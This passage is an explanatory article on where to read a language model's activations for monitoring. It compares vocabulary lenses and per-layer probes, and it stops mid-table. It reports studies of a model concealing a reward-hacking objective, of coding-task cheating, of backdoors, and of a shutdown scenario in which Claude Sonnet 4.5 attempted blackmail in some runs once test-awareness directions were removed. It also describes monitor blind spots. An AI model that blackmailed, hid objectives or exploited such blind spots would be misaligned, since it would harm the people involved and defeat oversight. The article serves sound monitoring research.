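# Where to Monitor a Language Model: Which Layers Can Be Read and Which Are Blind Spots

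## How a transformer carries information through its layers, and what it means to monitor them

Activation monitoring means inspecting activations, the numbers a language model computes on the way to its output, to learn what the model is doing. Every layer produces activations, and a large model has dozens of layers. A tool may detect a concept easily in the middle layers but not at all near the first or last, so whoever builds a monitor has to choose which layers to inspect.

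Most oversight of AI agents today works from outside, with a second model checking the agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that pre-deployment tests show several of the properties this checking depends on are weakening. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested without written working and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached problems that would take about six. Reasoning that a model never writes down still has to pass through its activations, and some monitors already use this. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on activations, that detect an internal signal accompanying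 reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, which processes text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for the token at each position, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through the layers. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

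A layer has two components. The first, attention, carries information between positions. At each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. For example, after "The keys on the table", the model needs attention to carry information from "keys" to "table" so that it can predict the verb "are". The second component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, is a small network that processes each position separately. MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

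Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. If hₖ stands for the residual stream after layer k, and mₖ for its value halfway through that layer, then (leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation) the layer computes

mₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = mₖ + MLPₖ(mₖ)

After 20 layers, the residual stream is the token's original vector plus 40 updates, two from each layer. An early update stays in the sum unless a later component adds its opposite, so a monitor may still be able to read a concept several layers after it was written. This is harder because all 40 updates share one vector, and later layers may represent the same concept along a different direction.

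The final step, unembedding, multiplies the last vector by a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each row yields one token's score, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities.

### What the first and last layers hold

The vector that enters the first layer for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Only attention adds context, and one layer of attention doesn't add much. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that little of the eventual answer is readable at this stage. They gave four openly available models passages of Wikipedia cut off at random points, and at every layer they used a trained translator, the tuned lens, to turn the residual stream into a guess at the next token. In one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens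 in English text, compared with only 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early common-token guesses had changed by the last layer, as had almost all of the first-layer guesses that were rare tokens.

Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model guessing from word frequency until it has more information. They may be right, and they ran checks on the lens to support this interpretation. But a lens trained to match the final output would also predict common words wherever it could decode little, so the result is better evidence of how little can be read from the first layer than of what the model is doing there.

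The final layers pose a different problem, because readouts there can show only the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The researchers then inspected the activations at the token "ook" in "crookedly" with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a tool that converts an activation into a ranked list of words. The top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "fruit" and "thinking" also appeared at intermediate depths. In the final few layers, the next token, "edly", replaced these words, so an overseer who looked only there would have seen no sign of the citrus fruits.

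### Counting layers in percentages

Models have different numbers of layers, so a layer number alone means little. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 22 of 80 is at 27.5%, so it is shallower than layer 12 of 32, which is at 37.5%. Layer 45 of 62 is at about 73%. Gurnee and colleagues also use relative depth, reporting 25 evenly spaced layers on a scale from 0 to 100.

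Expressing depth as a percentage is convenient, but two models may not do the same work at 40%. The percentage is also imprecise, because some authors count layers from zero and others from one, and some record the residual stream before a layer and others after it. In a 32-layer model, an offset of one layer changes the percentage by about three points, which is small compared with the width of the bands discussed here but larger than some differences between neighbouring layers.

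### Reading at one depth, injecting at another

An observer can read the activations at a layer without changing them, and that layer is called the read depth. The observer can also change the activations at a layer and let the model continue, and that layer is called the injection depth.

The commonest way to change them is steering, also called concept injection:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, v is a vector representing a concept, and α sets the strength. With h = (2, 1), v = (0, 1) and α = 3, the steered stream is (2, 4). A negative α suppresses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues compute v by recording the stream just before the model answers "Tell me about" some concept and subtracting the average of the same recording for 100 other concepts. Another method subtracts the average activation on prompts the model complies with from the average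 on prompts it refuses, which gives a direction for refusal. Researchers steer to change a model's behaviour, to test whether a direction affects that behaviour, or to plant a concept and test whether the model detects it.

The same v can also be used for reading. The dot product of h and v measures how strongly the concept is present without changing anything. This double use is probably why people confuse the best layer for reading a concept with the best layer for adding v. "Layer 20 works best for refusal" could mean that a detector separates refusals most cleanly at layer 20, or that adding the vector there changes the most answers. Neither implies the other, because later layers may amplify, transform or cancel a change made at layer 20, whereas a reading at layer 20 covers only what has accumulated by that point.

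Gupta and colleagues showed that the effect of injecting an activation can depend on the layer where it is injected. They took Pythia-6.9B's activation at the answer position while it was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and substituted it for the corresponding activation while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they made the swap in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they made it past a transition point, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead, because too few layers remained to recover the right kind of answer.

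The architecture also sets a hard limit on what a monitor can detect. Within one forward pass, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, so a concept injected at layer 20 does not change the activations at layer 12, at that position or any later one. The injection can affect layer 12 only after the model outputs a token influenced by it and that token is fed back in as input. Until then, a monitor below the injection layer cannot detect it.

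### Present, readable, used, reportable

Claims that a model "knows" something at a certain layer conflate four separate questions: whether the information is present in the activation, whether a given outside tool can read it, whether the model uses it to compute its output, and whether the model can report it when asked.

Information can be present in a layer, readable by a probe, and used by later layers, but evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. If a simple probe predicts a property accurately from activations, the information is present and readable, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it. If the probe fails, the property may be absent or encoded in a form too complicated for that probe. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by deleting the direction the probe relies on and checking whether the model gets worse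 at a task. A drop in performance indicates that the model was relying on what the deletion removed. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

A line-wrapping experiment by Gurnee and colleagues distinguishes the four. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage broken into lines of a fixed width and one of three tasks. For each task, they recorded whether number words appeared in the J-lens, then repeated the run with an intervention that swapped any count in the forties for one in the sixties, in the directions the J-lens reads.

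| Task | Positions where the J-lens shows a number | Normal output | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | breaks the line at about the right column | same break |
| State the line width | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | more than 20 | F | S |

In the first row, the model needs some measure of line length to break lines in the right place, so the information is present and in use. The J-lens does not show it, and changing the directions that the J-lens reads does not affect the line break. Yet the model can report the width, as the second row shows. The answers for this one piece of information are therefore yes, no (for this tool), yes and yes. The pattern was consistent across eleven passages, though that is a small sample.

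That last "yes" needs qualifying, because asking for the width made the number visible to the J-lens. An overseer can therefore learn from a requested self-report what the model can retrieve once asked, but little about what a passive reader would have seen before the question.

A monitor can also read information that the model isn't using for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore used the label only to answer questions about the language.

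The model's self-reports seem to depend on a small part of the activation. For a typical concept vector, the part that can be built from a few J-lens word directions made up only 6–7% of the variance. In one experiment, the model was told to think of an item from a category, and then either this part or the remainder was swapped, at equal strength, to try to make it name a different item. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A probe trained on the whole vector can use both parts, which is one reason to expect probe results and self-reports to differ.

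### Scoring a detector

An alarm may work as long as the information it needs is present and readable, even if the model doesn't use that information. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for models with an implanted backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. The probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although nobody had shown that the model used the direction the probe read. An implanted backdoor may well be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises by itself.

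A detector gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold that an overseer picks. Suppose three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four normal ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three harmful cases, a recall of 67%, and one of the four normal ones, a false positive rate of 25%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random normal one. The harmful case scores higher in all but one of the twelve possible pairs (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

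Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can hide the difference that matters most when choosing a layer, which is how many harmful cases each probe catches at the false positive rate the monitor will use. For example, probes at two layers could both have an AUROC of 0.90. At the first layer, 80% of harmful cases score above every normal case and the other 20% look just like normal ones. At the second, every harmful case scores above 90% of normal cases but below the top 10%. If the false positive rate is fixed at 1%, perhaps because there are few reviewers, the first probe catches about 80% of harmful cases and the second catches none.

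Recall at a fixed false positive rate shows this, and the rate has to be low because harmful cases are usually rare. If a service handles a million normal exchanges and 100 harmful ones, the better of the two probes raises 10,000 false alarms at a 1% false positive rate and finds about 80 of the harmful exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to 1,000 but also lower recall. Checking that a probe achieves 0.1% takes thousands of normal examples, because a single false alarm in a test set of 500 is already a rate of 0.2%.

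## Reading words out of each layer with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Each detector discussed so far tests for one property chosen in advance. A vocabulary lens instead takes the residual stream at any layer and position and returns a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary, which an overseer can read without knowing what to expect. The three best-known lenses differ in how they handle the layers between the activation and the final token-scoring step.

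### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens dates from 2020 and makes no attempt to bridge them. It scores hₖ, the residual stream after layer k, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

logit lens(hₖ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₖ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final layer normalisation. The method needs no training and works well in late layers, where the residual stream already contains most of the information that determines the model's token scores. In earlier layers it often returns word fragments. Later layers may move a concept onto a different direction, so applying W_U to an early activation can decode it in the wrong coordinates.

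The tuned lens, from 2023, translates the activation first. Each layer gets its own matrix Aₖ and constant vector bₖ:

tuned lens(hₖ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

Researchers fit both by running the model on ordinary text and adjusting them until the readout at layer k is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. As a result, the translator can use any clue that correlates with the final output. If an activation indicates only that the output will be a colour, training pushes the translator to give the most likely colour, even if the model has not yet determined which object the question is about.

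The Jacobian lens (J-lens), introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses cause and effect instead of correlation. A tiny nudge to hₖ at position t shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the shift for every possible nudge. The J-lens averages it over source positions t, over target positions t′ from t onwards, and over a collection of prompts:

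Jₖ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₖ,t

J-lens(hₖ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₖhₖ))

If Jₖ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jₖ from 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, which takes one backward pass per residual-stream dimension for each sequence. Ten sequences were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses. Jₖ only has to be computed once, and afterwards the lens adds only one matrix multiplication to each reading. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the shift at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the lists noisier.

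Each row of W_U Jₖ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token. An overseer can therefore score a single word, such as "fraud", without ranking the whole vocabulary. Researchers can also use the directions to edit the activation. To exchange two words, they put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries of c measure how strongly each word is present, and

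h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

trades them, with σ swapping the entries. The rest of the activation stays as it was.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words, "spider", whose row in W_U is (1, 0), and "web", whose row is (0, 1). In the middle of this model, "spider" lies along the second axis. Later layers rotate everything a quarter-turn clockwise, so (x, y) becomes (y, −x). The middle layer's activation is h = (1, 3), which is mostly "spider" in that layer's coordinates. This example ignores normalisation.

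| Lens | Vector it scores | "spider" | "web" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | web |
| J-lens | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | spider |

The J-lens is right because its matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), performs the same rotation as the later layers.

Real layers do more than rotate, and their effect depends on the prompt, so the J-lens averages the Jacobian over many prompts. Suppose one prompt asks what the animal spins, so that the later layers turn "spider" into "web". The Jacobian for that prompt might have rows (0, −1) and (−1, 2), which sends h to (−3, 5), and the top word is "web" again. On another prompt, with rows (0, 3) and (−1, −2), h goes to (9, −7). The average of the two matrices is exactly the rotation. Over a thousand real prompts the cancellation is only approximate, but averaging still keeps the model's general tendency to say a word and removes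 most of what a particular context does with that word.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, collects invited responses to the paper from outside researchers. In one response, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests why the Jacobian lens works better than a trained translator. In his account, a translator fitted by regression learns what usually follows from an activation, including conclusions the model reaches only in later layers. The Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to the activation, which is too small to trigger that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

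### Which lens works at which depth

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before 58% depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% depth onwards.

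The J-lens recovered the most intermediate steps on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected of a lens that predicts the next token. It predicts that token better than the other two lenses at every depth, while the J-lens is the worst of the three through most of the network. That weakness hardly matters to an overseer, who can read the output itself a moment later.

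| Relative depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | noise | little that depends on the input | noise |
| about 38–58% | mostly fragments | expected output | intermediate steps |
| about 62–92% | intermediate steps | expected output | intermediate steps |
| last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

The tuned lens's entry in the first row comes from a separate check. In those layers, its matrix Aₖ has almost no effect, and when the researchers removed the constant bₖ, its readouts became nearly identical to the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every input, so its main effect must be to favor some tokens over others regardless of the input. This could also explain why Gupta and colleagues' tuned lens returned common words at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, although that is a different model.

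The gap between the logit lens and the J-lens also appears in a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens shows "Spiders" at layer 21 (62% depth), whereas the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 (76%). This is a single prompt, but others are easy to try because Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces open-source code and a public demonstration on open models.

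### Three regions in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers of their Claude models into an early "sensory" region, a middle "workspace" and a late "motor" region. The workspace runs from about L38 to about L92, where the numbers are percentages of the model's depth. In a model with 80 layers, it would cover roughly layers 30 to 73. These borders are approximate because the researchers sampled only 25 layers, about four percentage points apart. The lower border could lie anywhere between L33 and L38.

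The first evidence for the regions comes from the J-lens directions. For each layer, the researchers computed how similar each word's direction is to every other word's, then compared these patterns between layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle, and a small group at the end. The researchers caution that some models change more gradually and that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

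Four further statistics change at about the same depths.

| Statistic | First third | Middle | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top tokens include the model's next token | almost never | slowly rising | jumps steeply |
| How sharply the scores peak on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | near zero | high | falls |
| How far the top token persists across neighbouring positions, compared with chance (autocorrelation) | near chance | highest | falls towards chance |
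| What share of the residual stream's dimensions the J-lens directions span | small | most | larger still |

Excess kurtosis is zero when token scores follow a bell curve, as random scores roughly do, and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. Persistence, meaning how long the same words stay at the top of the list, distinguishes the middle layers from the final ones. In the middle layers, a topic such as citrus fruit can stay at the top for many tokens in a row, whereas the final layers' prediction of the next token changes at every step.

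The upper border is less certain than the lower one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they placed it after looking at the data, without a principled definition of a "motor" representation. Predictions of the next token also sometimes appear in the middle layers.

Layers within the workspace also differ in what they hold. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first intermediate result, 21, reaches the top of the J-lens ranking at about L71, 42 follows at about L79, and 49 gets there only in the last few layers. The researchers confirmed this order without the J-lens. They averaged activations over many prompts that shared an intermediate value, then used the differences between these averages to replace one value with another at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around L71, and replacing 42 changed it at around L79, so a monitor that read only L60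 would have missed both.

Early and late workspace layers also seem to use a word differently. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" at L75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at L38–54 barely affected the first task, but the model then named France about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. The late direction apparently represents an intention to say the word, while the early one represents a concept that the model can also use to avoid saying it. For an overseer, "bomb" at L80 may therefore mean something different from "bomb" at L45.

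### A check that doesn't depend on the lens

All of the border statistics come from the J-lens, so a lens that simply stopped working below L38 would produce the same lower border. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with ambiguous inputs. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. Using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, they raised α from 0 to 1 and measured, at every layer, how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

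s = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

If a layer only passes the blend along, s rises steadily with α. If the model has settled on one country, s stays near 0 and then jumps to near 1. In the early layers, s rose roughly in proportion to α, and from about L38 onwards it jumped.

Something in the model therefore changes near the lower border, whichever lens one uses, but more gradually than the word "border" suggests. The range of α over which s climbs from 10% to 90% narrows steeply between about L21 and L42. Even halfway through the model, on evenly balanced blends, the part of the activation outside the J-space (the part that a few J-lens directions can't reproduce) often still lay between the two countries. The experiment tested only country names, and only at the position where the blend was inserted.

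The workspace takes its name from a theory in neuroscience that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. In that theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store of limited capacity, and entry is all-or-none. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that nobody had shown all-or-none entry for the J-space. The researchers then added further analyses, including this experiment. Dehaene and colleagues accept that these analyses point to a system with limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

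### How much the middle layers hold

To estimate how many words are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens directions. They added directions, with positive weights only, until another one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The resulting count, called the occupancy, was near zero through the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the workspace. At that count, the J-lens directions explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than the same number of random directions. Anthropic's summary loosely describes this as less than a tenth of the "overall activity". Variance is a poor guide to importance, and the swap experiments in the previous section showed that this small part of the activation largely controls what the model reports.

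The 25 directions also don't amount to 25 ideas. After reading only the word "shark", the model had "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine" in its J-lens list. Gurnee and colleagues gave it lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were among the top 25 tokens. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

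These limits affect how densely a monitor has to sample tokens. The researchers asked the model to copy the sentence about the crooked painting while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. The fruit appeared at the token "ook" and the answer, seven, at the token "on". Across many trials, a concept and a computed answer shared a token 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. A monitor that samples one token in ten, or reads only the last token of each message, could easily detect the fruit and miss the arithmetic.

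### Audits with the J-lens

The most direct evidence that the choice of lens matters comes from a model with a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes. Gurnee and colleagues read the workspace layers at the start of the model's responses and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens. Both words appeared on all three kinds of prompt they tried, even neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

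The researchers chose the two words based on the objective, which they already knew. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly words like "assistant" and "chat". Nanda is very impressed by the result as a way to generate hypotheses, but warns that such narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time. An objective learned during normal training might produce a weaker signal.

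Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked it for an ordinary credit-card validator, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the lens's list of words at the start of the reply. The same words were already prominent in an earlier version of the model, which had trained on documents about such cheating but had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. So the words may reflect the documents a model was trained on as much as its behavior. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing suspicious in any version.

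The team also audited models without implanted goals. In one case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored the results and reported invented progress. The J-lens list partway through the false results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had interpreted them as a prompt injection, text meant to manipulate a model that reads it. Nanda writes that this explanation wouldn't have occurred to him on a first reading.

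The audit most directly relevant to safety testing used a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model reads the emails, "leverage" and "threat" appear in the J-lens, but so do "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words from the workspace layers at every position and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

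| | Unmodified model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model stated that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of being tested was one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still declined in 167 of the 180 runs. Nanda is more hesitant, because removing the direction for "test" also makes the model less likely to write the word "test", and a model that has just written "this is clearly a test" will tend to act on that sentence. Banning the words from the output might therefore have had a similar effect. He still expects that awareness had some real effect, and the change from 0 to 13 runs is hard to put down to chance. But the experiment can't separate the effect of holding the belief from the effect of writing it down. In 71% of the transcripts,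 an overseer could already read "this is a test" without a lens.

A simple score that Gurnee and colleagues built from the J-lens gives the more relevant figure for routine monitoring. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. They compared it with natural language autoencoders, which are trained to describe an activation in sentences. In transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUROC of 0.85. This is a weak alarm at such a low base rate, because a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would produce about 4,700 false alarms and at most 198 correct ones. The labels may also be wrong, since they come from another interpretability tool.

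The same doubt applies to a comparison in which an AI investigator judged eighteen claims about six transcripts. With J-lens readings from a single layer, L71, it did about as well as with the autoencoder on four transcripts but clearly worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. One claim it rejected with the J-lens was that the model had represented a user as Russian before the first Russian cue in the message. Either the J-lens failed to show this representation, or the autoencoder, whose output helped define the correct answers, produced a false description.

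### Replications and the limits of a vocabulary

Nanda and two of his students repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, using a J-lens computed from only 25 prompts. The regions were less distinct than in Claude. He sees four or five bands in total, including two or three overlapping ones where Claude has a single workspace, so the borders at L38 and L92 need checking in any other model. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the lens recovered intermediate steps on the multilingual and spelling-error prompts. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model.

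The two-step factual questions gave an ambiguous result in Qwen. Swapping the intermediate step, such as France, changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself, such as Paris, always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that the directions for a country and its capital are so closely related that changing one also changes the other. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17 points earlier in depth than swaps of the answer. The evidence that the J-lens reads genuine reasoning steps is therefore stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

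The J-lens's output also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokens include whole Chinese phrases, and on ambiguous sentences, such as the first line of what might be a poem, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does this mean". Suppressing these directions made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, although deleting them did little. Nanda suspects that English-centred models have a similar representation, which the lens can't show because no single English token expresses it.

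The J-lens also shows only the start of some ordinary long words, such as "black" in the blackmail scenario and "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens as an alternative. It averages the activations from passages where the model is about to say a given word and contrasts them with those for other words. It reads words of up to four tokens about as well as short ones. But researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance (theirs has about 12,700 words), and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

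### Are the early layers unreadable?

Below about L38, the J-lens and the logit lens both return mostly noise, but a layer can still hold readable information when they do. At the very start of the network, the residual stream is the current token's input vector, so looking up the nearest entry in the model's input table recovers the word exactly. Lenses that decode activations by their relation to the output can miss this word completely.

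The J-lens can read some content in the early region. In the experiment with ambiguous inputs, the names of unblended countries began to appear in its lists after a few layers, well before L38. An overseer gains little from this, because the country's name is already in the text, but it does show that readable content appears before the workspace begins.

Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether early layers hold assessments that the text doesn't contain, such as a suspicion of fraud. These layers may do only low-level parsing, with nothing yet in a form the model could put into words. Or they may hold such assessments in a form the J-lens fails to translate, because it uses a single averaged matrix to approximate more than 60% of the network. That approximation is probably least accurate in the early layers, where the lens also finds the least.

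Two of the results above favour the first explanation, and neither relies on the J-lens. Early activations tracked the blend of two countries without settling on either, and replacing an intermediate result in the arithmetic problem had no effect until about L71. Both results concern conclusions that plausibly take many layers to reach, so they are much weaker evidence about simpler judgements, such as whether a message is rude or a request concerns weapons. A model might make those judgements early and store them in directions with no clear link to any output word. Testing for them requires a tool trained on the early activations themselves, such as a probe.

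## Training a probe at every layer and choosing which one to trust

Unlike a vocabulary lens, a probe can use any direction that separates its labelled examples, even one not linked to an output word. But the result depends heavily on the examples, and a probe that separates them perfectly may be detecting something other than the intended property. To decide which layer to read, researchers usually run a layer sweep, training the same kind of probe separately at every layer and comparing the scores.

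### The steps of a layer sweep

1. Collect labelled transcripts, ideally in pairs that differ only in the property.
2. Choose which tokens to read, leaving out any that state the label. If the prompt contains "You are a deceptive assistant", a probe that reads those tokens only has to recognise the word "deceptive".
3. Run the model over each transcript and store the residual stream at the chosen tokens after every layer.
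4. At each layer, reduce a transcript to one vector or score, for instance by taking the last token or averaging over all of them (this is called pooling), and fit a probe.
5. Cross-validate. Split the transcripts into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Both members of a pair must go into the same part, or the probe will face near-copies of its training examples.
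6. Test the promising layers on data of a different kind, with another format, another source or another way of showing the property.

Most sweeps use one of two probes. The mass-mean probe, also known as difference-in-means, requires only two averages. If μ⁺ is the average activation on examples with the property and μ⁻ the average on examples without it, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(x) = θ · x

Logistic regression searches for the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels:

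p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

minimise −Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ|w|²

Here yᵢ is 1 if example i has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could easily memorise its training set, because an activation has thousands of dimensions and there may be only a few hundred examples.

The two probes can disagree even on simple data. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with class averages (1, 1) and (0, 0). Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 for the first and 3 for the second. The mass-mean direction is (1, 1), which weights both coordinates equally, so noise in the second coordinate limits its AUROC to 0.68. With enough data and a small penalty, logistic regression puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate and reaches an AUROC above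 0.999. This helps if the first coordinate represents the property, but logistic regression would rely on it just as heavily if it represented an incidental feature of the training set, such as prompt length.

### One model, three behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. For deception, they built pairs of prompts from 306 true statements. The system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant begins the same true statement, which is cut off five words before its end so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only the tokens of this unfinished statement, which are identical in both versions.

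In cross-validation, the mass-mean probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. The researchers chose layer 12 (37.5% depth), the earliest layer with the top score. They then tested five probes from that layer on two unseen datasets. The probes combined the two formulas with different kinds of pooling.

In one of these, AI Liar, the question and answer are again identical within each pair, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer deceptive. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992. In the other, Roleplaying, both members of a pair share a scenario that gives the model's character a reason to lie, but one answer is honest and the other is a lie. The best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.706 on Roleplaying.

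Because the wording is identical, the probe can't rely on the statement itself, but attention can still carry information from the system prompt into the statement's tokens. A probe that detected traces of the prompt, such as a suggested dishonest persona, would score perfectly in training. It would probably do well on AI Liar, where the prompts also differ, and badly on Roleplaying, where they don't. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

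Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size also matters. In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research trained a logistic probe on similar pairs at layer 22 of 80 (27.5% depth) in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio report that this probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

They repeated the procedure for sycophancy, where the assistant agrees with a user's false claim, and for high-stakes situations, such as a dam at risk of failing.

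| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Best AUROC on unfamiliar data | Layers where steering worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (37.5%) | 1.000 | 0.992 on AI Liar, 0.706 on Roleplaying | 11–15 |
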